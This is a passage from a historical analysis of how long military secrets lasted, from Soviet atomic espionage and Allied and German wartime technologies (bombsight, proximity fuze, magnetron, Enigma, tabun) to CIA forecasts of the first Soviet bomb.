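Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and went to Los Alamos as one of its youngest physicists. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he sought out Soviet intelligence himself, which took some effort. According to Vassiliev's notes, he told his contact that the Soviet Union should keep abreast of the experiments so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. In December he delivered an update on the plutonium bomb, which Smithsonian magazine calls probably the first atomic secret to come out of Los Alamos. A cable of May 1945 also credits him with material on isotope separation. In August Lona Cohen, an American courier, carried more of his papers in a box of tissues past security agents at a railway station.

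The FBI identified Hall from a Venona decrypt and questioned him in the early 1950s, but he did not confess, and the government could not prosecute him without revealing that it had broken the code. He acknowledged his role only after the government released the cables in 1995.

David Greenglass had much less to give. He was an Army machinist who arrived at Los Alamos in the summer of 1944 and made models of parts for the implosion system. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a network of industrial spies, recruited him that winter through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass supplied handwritten notes, drawings and a sample of part of the bomb's trigger. He confessed in 1950.

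Hall and Greenglass were useful partly because the KGB could check Fuchs's reports against theirs. A single agent might exaggerate, or pass on American disinformation, as Kurchatov had feared in 1943. The KGB now had a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist describing the same weapon, and none of them knew that the others were spying.

In June 1945 the KGB used the same courier, Gold, for both Fuchs and Greenglass because no other was available. Gold collected papers from Fuchs in Santa Fe and then from Greenglass in Albuquerque. Fuchs's confession therefore led the FBI to Gold, Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg.

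### Nunn May, McNutt, Koval and Seborer

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked on a heavy-water reactor in Canada. In 1944 he made several visits to the Chicago laboratory that was developing reactors for plutonium. He passed what he had learned to Soviet intelligence in February 1945 and later supplied 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 and took documents that implicated May to the Canadian authorities. May confessed the following year.

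Russell McNutt was a civil engineer and an old friend of Rosenberg, who urged him to take a job with Kellex, a contractor designing the huge diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. From early 1944 he gave the KGB plant designs, the kind of practical information that Kikoin's group lacked. The KGB wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York. OSTI described him only as an unidentified source, "Fogel", who had turned down a move for family reasons. Historians identified him from Vassiliev's notebooks.

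George Koval, a GRU officer, was born in America to communist parents who took the family to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, which he did not disclose when he returned to America as a spy. The Army drafted him, noticed his high test scores and, by chance, assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a site in Ohio. He had access until 1946, but nobody outside the GRU can say with much confidence what he sent.

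Even less is known about Oscar Seborer, an Army technician at Los Alamos from late 1944 who later fled to the Soviet bloc. Haynes and his colleague Harvey Klehr identified him only in 2019, from FBI files and the notebooks. They established that he spied, but not what he passed. It took more than seventy years to find this fourth spy in the project's most closely guarded laboratory, so the list may not be complete.

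### Time to compromise for single secrets

The table counts from the date when one side first had each result.

| Secret | First held by Britain or America | Held by Moscow | Time to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb is feasible | July 1941 (Maud committee) | September to October 1941 | 2 to 3 months |
| The plutonium route | May 1940 (Turner's paper) | By March 1943 | At most 2 years 10 months |
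| Implosion | April 1943 (first proposal at Los Alamos) | December 1944 to February 1945 | 20 to 22 months |
| Description of the implosion bomb | End of February 1945 (design settled) | 2 June 1945 | 3 months |

Other starting dates are equally defensible. If the first secret began with Frisch and Peierls's calculation, it lasted about 18 months. Implosion was one man's minority idea until the summer of 1944, when Los Alamos found that a plutonium gun would not work and reorganised around implosion. Counted from then, the secret lasted about four to six months. The implosion row gives a range for Hall and Fuchs because it is not certain how much of the method Hall explained in December.

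In the last row, the time to compromise is minus six weeks if the result in question is a working bomb. Moscow received the description six weeks before the test of 16 July, when the American designers first learned that the bomb worked.

How quickly a secret leaked had little to do with how technically difficult it was. The feasibility finding and the bomb description each stayed secret for only two or three months because a spy was already close to the people who produced them. The plutonium route stayed secret longest, in a period when the KGB had no productive source in the American project. Ord's range of two months to two years fits every row of the table except the one for plutonium. The date in that row, March 1943, is the date of Kurchatov's letter, and the hints may have been in a Moscow file for some time by then.

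### Why security failed against one rival and held against two others

FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* gives the Manhattan Project's security totals from the official history: over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 suspected cases of espionage, about 200 of sabotage, and more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion. Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

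An internal history written in 1944 held that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information", according to Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. This was wrong, because Fuchs had already been passing diffusion research in New York. The claim was closer to the truth about Los Alamos, from which no known spy delivered anything until the last months of 1944.

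General Groves and his staff had priorities other than stopping Soviet spies. Haynes ranks the Soviet Union fourth among the targets of wartime counterintelligence, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. Wellerstein adds that Groves wanted to hide the project from Congress, which might have cut off its money, and from most of its own workers. After the war, Groves told a congressional hearing that he had designed his security system mainly to prevent indiscretions, not to root out disloyalty. Rules against loose talk do little to stop a physicist who spies deliberately and carefully.

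The FBI and Army counterintelligence also worked badly together. The Army did not tell the FBI about the project, which took a couple of years to find out, and by then Soviet intelligence already knew. In 1944 teams from both agencies followed the chemist Martin Kamen to a lunch with a Soviet officer in San Francisco and collided in the restaurant doorway. (The Soviets had the same trouble. For years the KGB courted Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia and then Chicago, without knowing that he was already working for the GRU.)

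The two agencies did catch people. The FBI saw Hiskey meet a GRU officer it was following, and the Army called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to rural Canada. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, lost his place on the project after he offered his help to a prominent local communist organiser whose house the FBI had bugged. Kamen also lost his place, though he said he had discussed only nuclear medicine and may have been telling the truth. Hiskey and Weinberg were caught because they met people who were already under surveillance, while both agencies were already watching Kamen himself. The Los Alamos spies used couriers whom nobody was watching, including a soldier's wife who rented a flat in Albuquerque to see him at weekends.

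Stricter vetting might have excluded some of the spies, but many physicists of that generation had been communists or sympathisers, and the project needed nearly every good one it could find. The Americans also accepted British clearances for the British team, which is how Fuchs got into Los Alamos even though the British had grounds to suspect that he had been a communist. Most of the spies volunteered, and OSTI finds that they usually acted from conviction, not for money, so the FBI often had no recruitment to detect. OSTI concludes that nobody could realistically have kept the Soviets out altogether. That is probably right for the period after 1943, though refusing Fuchs clearance would have removed the Soviets' fullest source.

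Germany and Japan had far fewer sympathisers among Western scientists than the Soviet Union did, and many of the project's physicists were refugees from Hitler or his allies. Both governments heard only rumours of a bomb programme. German intelligence in the United States was also inept. It sent a German-American back to run a secret radio station for its agents, but he worked for the FBI, which controlled what the station transmitted and used it to identify the agents. That network had no route to Los Alamos, so its failure is weak evidence of how well the laboratory's security would have withstood a capable German effort.

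## 1937 to 1945: radar, fuzes, nerve agents and codebreaking

The atomic bomb may not be a typical wartime secret, because the country that stole it was an ally with unusually many sympathisers among the people who built the bomb. Other secrets of the same war had different owners and rivals, and a few stayed secret for years.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, argued that such secrets could be kept. In April 1948 he told the American Society of Newspaper Editors that the usual claim to the contrary "flies in the face of the facts". Coolidge, Fechteler and colleagues (1956) reprinted his speech in a report to the Secretary of Defense on leaks and overclassification. The military journalist Hanson Baldwin, whom FAS quotes against Bush, concluded from history that no military secret lasts long, and that such secrets nearly always lose their importance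 anyway.

Bush thought a democracy could beat any totalitarian state in open competition over fundamental research, so he did not want to classify science in general. But he argued that somewhere between research and the finished weapon, perhaps earlier than people expect, publication begins to do more harm than good. After that point, he thought, a government should keep secret even whether a project has worked or failed, because an enemy that knows can prepare against a success or avoid wasting effort on a failure.

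Bush's main example was Asdic, which detected submerged submarines with pulses of sound. He said the Germans knew nothing about it and lost U-boats for a long time as a result, and that this was the main reason their submarine campaign started slowly. This is a poor example, because Asdic was a British development from the end of the First World War, and the Royal Navy's confidence in it was no secret in the 1930s. Germany had echo-ranging equipment of its own. Before the war, Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was training crews to attack on the surface at night, where Asdic could hardly detect them. A simpler explanation for the slow start is that Germany entered the war with only 57 U-boats, fewer than half of them suited to the Atlantic. Secrecy may still have hidden how well particular Asdic sets performed.

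Bush's other example was the atomic bomb, which he said had not leaked. That was true of Germany and Japan, the enemies he was talking about, but by 1948 Gouzenko's defection had already exposed Alan Nunn May as a Soviet spy. Coolidge and colleagues recognized that officials can assess only the disclosures that come to light, and that the ones they never discover probably include the real espionage.

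### The Norden bombsight and the proximity fuze

The Norden bombsight was a mechanical computer that used a bomber's speed, height and distance from the target to work out when to release the bombs. The US Navy was testing it by 1931, and the Army's air force adopted it in 1934. Armed guards watched over the sights in vaults, and every bombardier swore to protect the secret with his life.

Germany had the design of the Norden bombsight before the war began. Hermann Lang, a German-born machinist, worked as an assembly inspector at the Norden plant in New York. A contact in Brooklyn forwarded some of the drawings Lang had supplied to German military intelligence, and in October 1937 one of its officers, Nikolaus Ritter, sailed to New York to meet him. According to the Norden Retirees Club's *A Norden Bombsight Spy Story*, Lang explained that different teams, and even different companies, made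 the parts. Dividing the work did not protect the design from Lang, because he inspected the assembled sight. In 1938 he visited Germany and reconstructed the plans from memory, according to the FBI's account in *Duquesne Spy Ring*. A court later sentenced him to 18 years.

The FBI found out in early 1940 through William Sebold, a double agent whom German intelligence had told to contact Lang. Batvinis (2020) writes in *Duquesne Spy Ring* that J. Edgar Hoover quietly confirmed to President Roosevelt that Germany had held the secrets since 1938. The guards still stayed in place. The American government had been refusing to supply the sight to Britain, and in December 1941 the acting head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics still called it American air forces' main advantage over their potential enemies. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, reports that officials relaxed only after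 the Germans had shot down hundreds of bombers carrying the sight in 1943.

German engineers studied the Norden bombsight and judged it inferior to their own Lotfernrohr 7, according to Spencer (2024), in *A Wartime Necessity*. They may have borrowed more from it than that judgement suggests, because the first version of the German sight with gyroscopic stabilisation, which the Norden also used, appeared only in January 1941. Even if they did, the theft probably did little harm, because the Norden rarely performed as its makers promised. It needed a clear view of the target and a steady course. Between January 1943 and April 1945 the American Eighth Air Force dropped only 31.8 per cent of its bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

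The proximity fuze was more valuable. It is a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that sends out waves, detects their reflection from the target and sets off the explosive at close range. Before it existed, anti-aircraft gunners fired about 2,400 rounds for every aircraft they brought down. By the end of the war, rounds with the fuze were about six times as effective, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*.

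The idea of a proximity fuze gave nobody much of a lead. HistoryNet dates the first German attempts to the early 1930s, and W. A. S. Butement had invented the basic circuit in Britain by 1940. The hard part was making radio valves that would survive firing, when a shell undergoes up to 20,000 times the force of gravity and then spins at up to 30,000 revolutions a minute. American teams fired valves from guns, shot at them with rifles and whirled them in a centrifuge. By February 1941 they had valves that survived, and by May they had a basic electronic design. The fuze was tested successfully at sea in August 1942, and in January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* used it to shoot down a Japanese dive-bomber off Guadalcanal.

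Some American generals had advised against developing the fuze for fear that an enemy would copy or jam it. At first only ships used it, over water where nobody was likely to recover a dud. Commanders did not approve it for land targets in Europe until October 1944. That December, German troops in the Ardennes overran a dump containing thousands of shells fitted with it. *Shells hunt targets by radio*, an article published soon afterwards, reports that the Germans did not know what they had captured and retreated without taking any. They did gather fragments of exploded shells elsewhere in the battle, but according to Invention & Technology, they could not piece them together before the war ended. Flight Journal cites an American intelligence estimate from February 1945, less than three months before Germany surrendered, that Germany would need at least six months to start production if it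 had obtained the technology.

The Soviet Union obtained a complete fuze that same December. Julius Rosenberg took it from the Emerson radio company, where he was an Army inspector, and gave it to his KGB contact, Alexander Feklisov, as a wrapped Christmas present (Usdin, 2005, *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates*). Rosenberg's network also included Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, engineers who worked out how to mass-produce radar at Western Electric. They could move freely around the plant because experience with one weapon often helped with another. The Army had fired Barr as a communist in February 1942, but Western Electric hired him within a month without checking why he had left.

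The network handed over more than 20,000 pages, plus a 12,000-page design manual for the P-80, the first American jet fighter to become operational. Usdin doubts that this affected the war, since Soviet factories were struggling to make enough basic weapons and could not take on much high technology. The Soviets began mass-producing copies of the SCR-584, an American radar that guided anti-aircraft guns, in 1949, about five years after the theft. The Los Angeles Times' *Alexander Feklisov, 93; KGB spy was 'man behind the Rosenbergs'* reports Feklisov's claim that a fuze of this kind brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. That is weak evidence of the theft's value, because Soviet engineers had had more than fifteen years to develop their own fuze. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* notes that the official American monograph on radio fuzes remained Secret until 1960.

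### The cavity magnetron and the B-29

British officials worried that Germany would capture H2S, a radar that mapped the ground below, if they put it in bombers. H2S depended on the cavity magnetron, a valve that generates powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long. Waves this short give a sharper picture and need only a small aerial. John Randall and Harry Boot built their magnetron at Birmingham in February 1940. The Royal Air Force first used H2S on a raid at the end of January 1943, and within days German defences shot down a bomber carrying it near Rotterdam.

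Germany could have got the idea of the cavity magnetron without the wreck. According to Physics Today (1985), researchers in Europe and Japan had independently discovered very-high-frequency oscillations in simpler magnetrons in the mid-1920s. Cavity magnetrons followed in several countries. According to Burman (2012), N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov built a series of them in Leningrad in 1936 and 1937 and reported 300 watts at nine centimetres. Their results appeared in a Russian journal in April 1940, two months after Randall and Boot's success. Japanese engineers had a magnetron of similar power in 1939. In Germany, the Lorenz company had made one with four cavities by 1938, and a German patent application was filed that November. Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen (2013), in *The Cavity Magnetron*, therefore reject the common belief that Randall and Boot invented the device. Britain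 was ahead mainly in the power it could get from the valve in short pulses and in its decision to build radar around it.

German radar experts had decided that such short waves would return too weak an echo to be useful. Germany's centimetre-wave laboratories closed in November 1942, and on 15 January 1943 the air ministry declared the decision irrevocable. The bomber came down less than three weeks later. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) describes the response as unusually fast for wartime Germany. Within two weeks the country had a committee with far-reaching powers, which first met on 22 February.

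In an interview on Web of Stories, the British radar scientist Bernard Lovell recalled meeting, long afterwards, a man who had worked for the German radio company Telefunken and had been sent to collect the wreckage. Lovell asked him whether H2S had surprised the Germans. "Not particularly", the man said, because they already knew about the magnetron. This is an old memory, but it fits the patent and the Lorenz valve. Germany learned little new physics from the wreck, but it did learn which approach worked, just after the ministry had ended work on it.

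The Germans first used this knowledge to build countermeasures. By the autumn of 1943 they had receivers that could detect H2S transmissions and warn of aircraft carrying it. Building an equivalent radar took longer. NSARC's *German WW2 Radar* (2009) identifies the German LMS 10 magnetron as a copy of the British CV64, but centimetre-wave radar reached German night fighters only in the last months of the war.

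The Soviet Union acquired the B-29, the most advanced American bomber, with much less effort. The plane first flew in September 1942. Between July and November 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. Washington had refused to supply B-29s, and Stalin ordered an exact copy. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau dismantled one bomber and measured every part. Soviet mills did not make sheet metal in the American thicknesses, which were in fractions of an inch, so engineers had to recalculate many parts for the nearest metric thickness.

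The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947. By then Tupolev's engineers had had a complete B-29 for nearly three years, so most of the delay came from materials, factories and tacit knowledge. A stolen drawing would have helped them less. Tupolev had been designing a comparable bomber and gave it up to make the copy, so it is hard to estimate how long American secrecy delayed him.

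### Jet engines and foil strips

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry saw no reason to keep it secret, so the patent office published it. Whittle first ran an engine in April 1937, and Hans von Ohain ran one in Germany the same year. Von Ohain's patent lawyer had come across Whittle's patent, but von Ohain recalled that he and his colleagues assumed nobody was seriously pursuing the idea. Germany flew a jet aircraft in August 1939 and Britain in May 1941. Classifying the British engine work in those years could protect only the details, because the idea was already public.

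In 1933 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body, published detailed descriptions of 78 wing sections. Designers everywhere used them, and Spencer notes that opposing aircraft often had identical wing sections. Yet historians have criticised NACA for failing to see the importance of the jet engine, whose principle had been public since the early 1930s. Publication does not guarantee that a rival will notice a result or think it worth developing. Classifying a paper that a rival would have ignored has no benefit until the rival has some other reason to take an interest.

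Britain and Germany also both discovered that a cloud of foil strips, cut to about half a radar's wavelength, fills its screen with false echoes. Britain tested the method, which it called Window, in early 1942, and Germany had tested its version, Düppel, by the end of that year. Dropping the strips would give the enemy samples, and each side feared what they would do to its own defences. Britain held Window back for well over a year. Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, reportedly restricted even research on countermeasures.

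Each government was therefore hiding the method from a rival that already had it. British bombers dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and 12 of the 791 failed to return, a much lower loss rate than usual. Japanese airmen had used their own version in the Solomon Islands two months earlier, and German aircraft dropped Düppel over England that autumn. Secrecy had not delayed Germany's discovery at all, and it had left British bomber crews without Window's protection for more than a year. The delay had some benefit, since Britain used part of the time to develop radar that foil would affect less. But British planners did not know that Germany had also found the method when they judged the value of keeping it secret.

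### Tabun and the reading of Enigma

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made tabun while looking for new insecticides. A small laboratory spill made him and an assistant ill, and the company reported the compound to the army. A plant at Dyhernfurth in Silesia began production in 1942 and made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. Germany never used it in battle. British chemists first examined tabun in April 1945, when Allied troops captured shells containing it, so the secret had lasted more than eight years.

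Britain twice came close to discovering Germany's nerve agents. During the war, a team at Cambridge studied related phosphorus compounds and found some that acted on the body in the same way but were less deadly. Then in May 1943, British troops in Tunisia captured a German army chemist who described a new and extremely powerful agent. His interrogators wrote a report, but the specialists in Britain did not follow it up. Meanwhile, Germany's chemists had wrongly concluded from gaps in the American journals that the Allies had nerve agents too.

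Enigma was the cipher machine that the German armed forces used for much of their radio traffic. Polish mathematicians first broke it in late 1932 and passed their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, employed about 9,000 people at its peak, but the German command did not discover what they were doing. The British public learned of the codebreaking in 1974 from *The Ultra Secret* by F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, although a French officer had described part of the story in a book a year earlier.

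Allied commanders had to hide the source whenever they acted on a decrypt. Before attacking a convoy, for example, they might send a reconnaissance aircraft where the convoy's crews would see it, to give the enemy another explanation for the attack. German officers did become suspicious and held several inquiries, but they blamed spies, radar and the tracking of radio signals. German cryptologists knew that Enigma could be broken in theory but thought the work required was impractical. The German navy still added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines as a precaution in February 1942, and Bletchley lost most of the U-boats' Atlantic traffic for ten months.

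Britain and the United States kept this secret from their enemies but, as with the atomic bomb, failed to keep it from their Soviet ally. John Cairncross worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypts to Soviet intelligence, including material about German forces before the battle of Kursk. The Soviets could use the information against the German army and had no reason to reveal its source to Germany.

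Luck also helped keep secrets. In June 1942 an American newspaper printed the Japanese order of battle at Midway. Bush thought this made it obvious to any enemy agent that the United States was reading Japanese codes, but by his account Japan did nothing. He told the editors the story as a warning, though it also undermines his claim that secrets last when people guard them properly.

### Why some secrets held

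FAS treats the chance of espionage as directly proportional to the number of people who know a secret, which is the easiest thing for its owner to control. These cases fit that rule badly. Carnegie Science's *Developing Proximity Fuze* counts 112 companies and 22 million fuzes, yet neither Germany nor Japan obtained a working example that it could recognise. Thousands of people kept quiet about Bletchley for three decades. Norden lost its secret in 1938, years before its workforce passed 20,000. Most workers on a large project see only their own part of it, but Lang and Rosenberg were both inspectors, who saw the finished device. An owner probably gains more by limiting the number of people who can describe the whole thing and have some reason to give it away, though that would not have prevented the capture of a device.

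Exposure in use better predicts which secrets were lost. Germany had H2S within a week of the first raid, and the Soviet Union had a B-29 less than eight weeks after the bomber's first combat mission. The fuze stayed secret for nearly two years while it was used over the sea. Tabun stayed secret because Germany never used it in combat, so Germany gained at most a possible deterrent from it. The breaking of Enigma is an exception, because the Allies could act on what they read without revealing how they had learned it.

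Whether a rival was looking for a secret mattered less than one might expect. Germany had looked for a proximity fuze for a decade without success, while it had the cavity magnetron and was not looking for a use for it. Disbelief protected several secrets for longer than guards could have. The British discounted a description of tabun, and the Germans discounted reasons to distrust Enigma. In November 1939 a German physicist anonymously sent the British embassy in Oslo an account of several new German weapons. Many officials thought it was a trick until R. V. Jones, a young scientist in air intelligence, showed how much of it was right. An owner cannot rely on disbelief, because it can end quickly, as it did when the German air ministry changed its mind about centimetre waves within two weeks of seeing the wreck.

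Counting from the first successful test, or from the first working version where there was none, most of these secrets lasted longer than the two months to two years that Ord estimates for the atomic bomb. The exceptions are the B-29 and the discoveries that both sides made independently.

| Secret | First working version | How and when a rival got it | Time to compromise | What the rival could do with it |
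|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norden bombsight | United States, by 1931 | Germany, from Lang, 1938 | About 7 years | Little; it preferred its own sight |
| Proximity fuze | United States, August 1942 | Soviet Union, from Rosenberg, December 1944 | 2 years 4 months | Nothing during the war |
| Cavity magnetron in radar | Britain, February 1940 | Germany, from a shot-down bomber, February 1943 | 3 years, though Germany already knew the principle | Detectors within the year; night-fighter radar in the last months of the war |
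| B-29 bomber | United States, September 1942 | Soviet Union, after a forced landing, July 1944 | 22 months | A copy flew in May 1947 |
| Jet engine | Britain, April 1937 | Germany, by its own work, 1937 | Less than a year | It flew a jet first, in August 1939 |
| Foil strips | Britain, early 1942 | Germany, by its own tests, 1942 | Less than a year | It could have used them before Britain did |
| Tabun | Germany, December 1936 | Britain, from captured shells, April 1945 | 8 years 4 months | Nothing before Germany's defeat |
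| Reading of Enigma | Poland, late 1932 | Germany, not during the war | More than 12 years | Nothing |
| Reading of Enigma | Poland, late 1932 | Soviet Union, from Cairncross, by 1943 | At most 10 to 11 years | It used the decrypts against Germany |

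## 1945 to 1949: the Soviet bomb and the years espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Moscow had held a description of the American bomb since June 1945, so most of the delay must have had causes other than ignorance of the design. Historians still disagree about how much time espionage saved.

### American forecasts

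Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime bomb work from Washington, warned the Secretary of War in September 1944 that the American lead was temporary. Physicists everywhere had known the basic facts before the war, and Bush and Conant thought any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years, which would be 1948 or 1949 if counted from the first American test. General Groves said it could take up to twenty years, because he doubted the ability of Soviet industry and was counting on a shortage of ore. By December 1945 he was claiming that the United States controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

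The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued its first forecast of the Soviet bomb in October 1946 and revised it regularly until the test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces most of these forecasts. The July 1948 figures also appear in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman. *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) cites the estimate of 1 July 1949.

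| Date of estimate | Earliest possible Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1951 | Not given |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury remarks that the estimates became more precise and less accurate as analysts worked on them. The last one in the table appeared five days before the test. British intelligence came somewhat closer, with a forecast of January 1951. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, a CIA paper of 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test, and Truman announced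 the explosion on 23 September.

### Why the forecasts missed

Analysts had little direct evidence. Soviet scientists had stopped discussing nuclear work in public, and by March 1948 the CIA's field staff were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. So the analysts relied on what they thought they could measure, above all uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and Britain and America had bought up most foreign sources and restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts concluded that the uranium shortage would cancel out anything Moscow gained from spies or captured German scientists.

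The analysts had better evidence but set it aside. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from its ore. The factory was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed that three railway wagons of it had left for a uranium plant near Moscow. The monthly output was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, and in June 1947 the analysts noted that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they trusted the figures for Soviet ore reserves, which they thought were too small to support such a project.

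The same June 1947 report put the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at January 1950. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had, at best, just started a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942, and would now advance at the American pace. The Americans had taken about two years and seven and a half months to get from that reactor to a bomb. Steury faults the CIA for using American experience as a timetable, but in this case the pace was right, and the error came from the starting date. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test.

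American officials knew about Alan Nunn May by then but not about Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass, though they had at least one hint. In February 1947 Bernard Baruch, who had led the American side in United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy, reportedly told a congressional committee that Soviet delegates used phrases and asked questions that only secret information could explain. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) reprints a newspaper story about his testimony.

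Many Americans also thought that a poor dictatorship could not manage such a project. Jackson and colleagues add that the government had shut most outside scientists out of intelligence work after the war, so few people who could have challenged the consensus ever saw it. Nancy Gallagher, one of Jackson's colleagues, suggests that officials such as Groves kept up the belief that Soviet science was slow because it strengthened their case for competing with Moscow instead of cooperating. She may be right, but the mistaken uranium figures are enough to explain most of the error.

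The CIA did learn correctly that the Soviet programme was behind schedule. Its July 1948 memorandum reported that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by a lack of progress. The analysts did not know how early the schedule was. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain that the scientists would miss the date.

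### From the decree to the test

The Soviet programme was still small when the war ended in Europe. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee to direct the work and a new administration to build and run the plants. The following January he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved, compared with a peak of about 125,000 in the Manhattan Project. About half of the Soviet workers were looking for uranium or mining it.

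In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get uranium for a bomb. It knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not produce enough. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that most of the early supply came from Eastern Europe. Steury points instead to deposits in the Urals, but Holloway's version fits better with the 200,000 people mining in Eastern Europe by 1951.

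Captured uranium supplied the Soviet project until the mines produced enough. In May 1945 a Soviet mission that included Khariton and Kikoin went to Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Ord also gives a year, but applies it to the first reactor for making plutonium. The experimental reactor is more plausible, since 100 tons of oxide contains about 85 tons of uranium and a graphite reactor of that kind needed about 50. American troops had removed some 1,000 tons of oxide from territory due to pass to Soviet control. If they had also found the oxide at Neustadt, they might have delayed the Soviet bomb by about as long as some historians think all the spies sped it up.

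The Soviets also recruited Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist born in St Petersburg who had made uranium metal for the German project. He helped set up the plant that supplied their reactors, the first of which started on 25 December 1946.

A much larger reactor in the Urals, built to make plutonium, started in June 1948. It soon had problems, partly because the aluminium around the uranium corroded. Some accounts describe a shutdown from January to March 1949. This seems more likely than the year-long closure Holloway recalled, because there is no room for one that long between the reactor's start and the test. Chemists then had to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel, and metallurgists had to shape it. By about June 1949 there was enough plutonium for a single bomb.

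Uranium enrichment went worse, and the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if they had produced it earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb, which is much easier to design.

After the test, Beria drove out to see Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests at Bikini in 1946 as an invited observer. Beria wanted to know if this explosion had looked the same.

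| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 9 months |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

The Soviet Union started its first reactor four years after the United States did, and it caught up very little afterwards. Both countries needed about two years and eight months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb. The Soviets had a description of the bomb from the start of that period, while the Americans had to invent it. But the Soviets were also rebuilding a ruined country and working with poor ore, and the design was of little use until they had plutonium.

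Most of the difference in time between the two projects arose before the first reactor. The American project had its first reactor within three months of receiving top priority in September 1942. The Soviet project took sixteen months from Stalin's decree, mainly because it had so little uranium. Stolen documents could not shorten the mining, refining and construction, or the months uranium had to spend in a reactor to produce enough plutonium.

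### How the Soviets used the stolen design

Kurchatov and Khariton decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly. Khariton told Holloway that they were under pressure to save time. Holloway thinks the Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy, since matching every detail would have cost more than adapting the design to Soviet parts. Failure also carried personal risks. Soviet scientists later told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and had reused it to hand out honours when it succeeded. Nobody has found the list, and Holloway doubts that it existed, but he thinks the story shows what the scientists feared. A design that had already worked was therefore valuable to them even if it saved no time.

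Most of the scientists never saw the stolen documents. Kurchatov could not reveal his sources, so he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas at seminars, and his colleagues investigated them independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). This gave him a reputation for brilliant intuition. Some colleagues assumed that another secret group was working on the same problems. The procedure protected the spies and tested their information, but Soviet scientists spent time on questions to which Kurchatov already had an answer.

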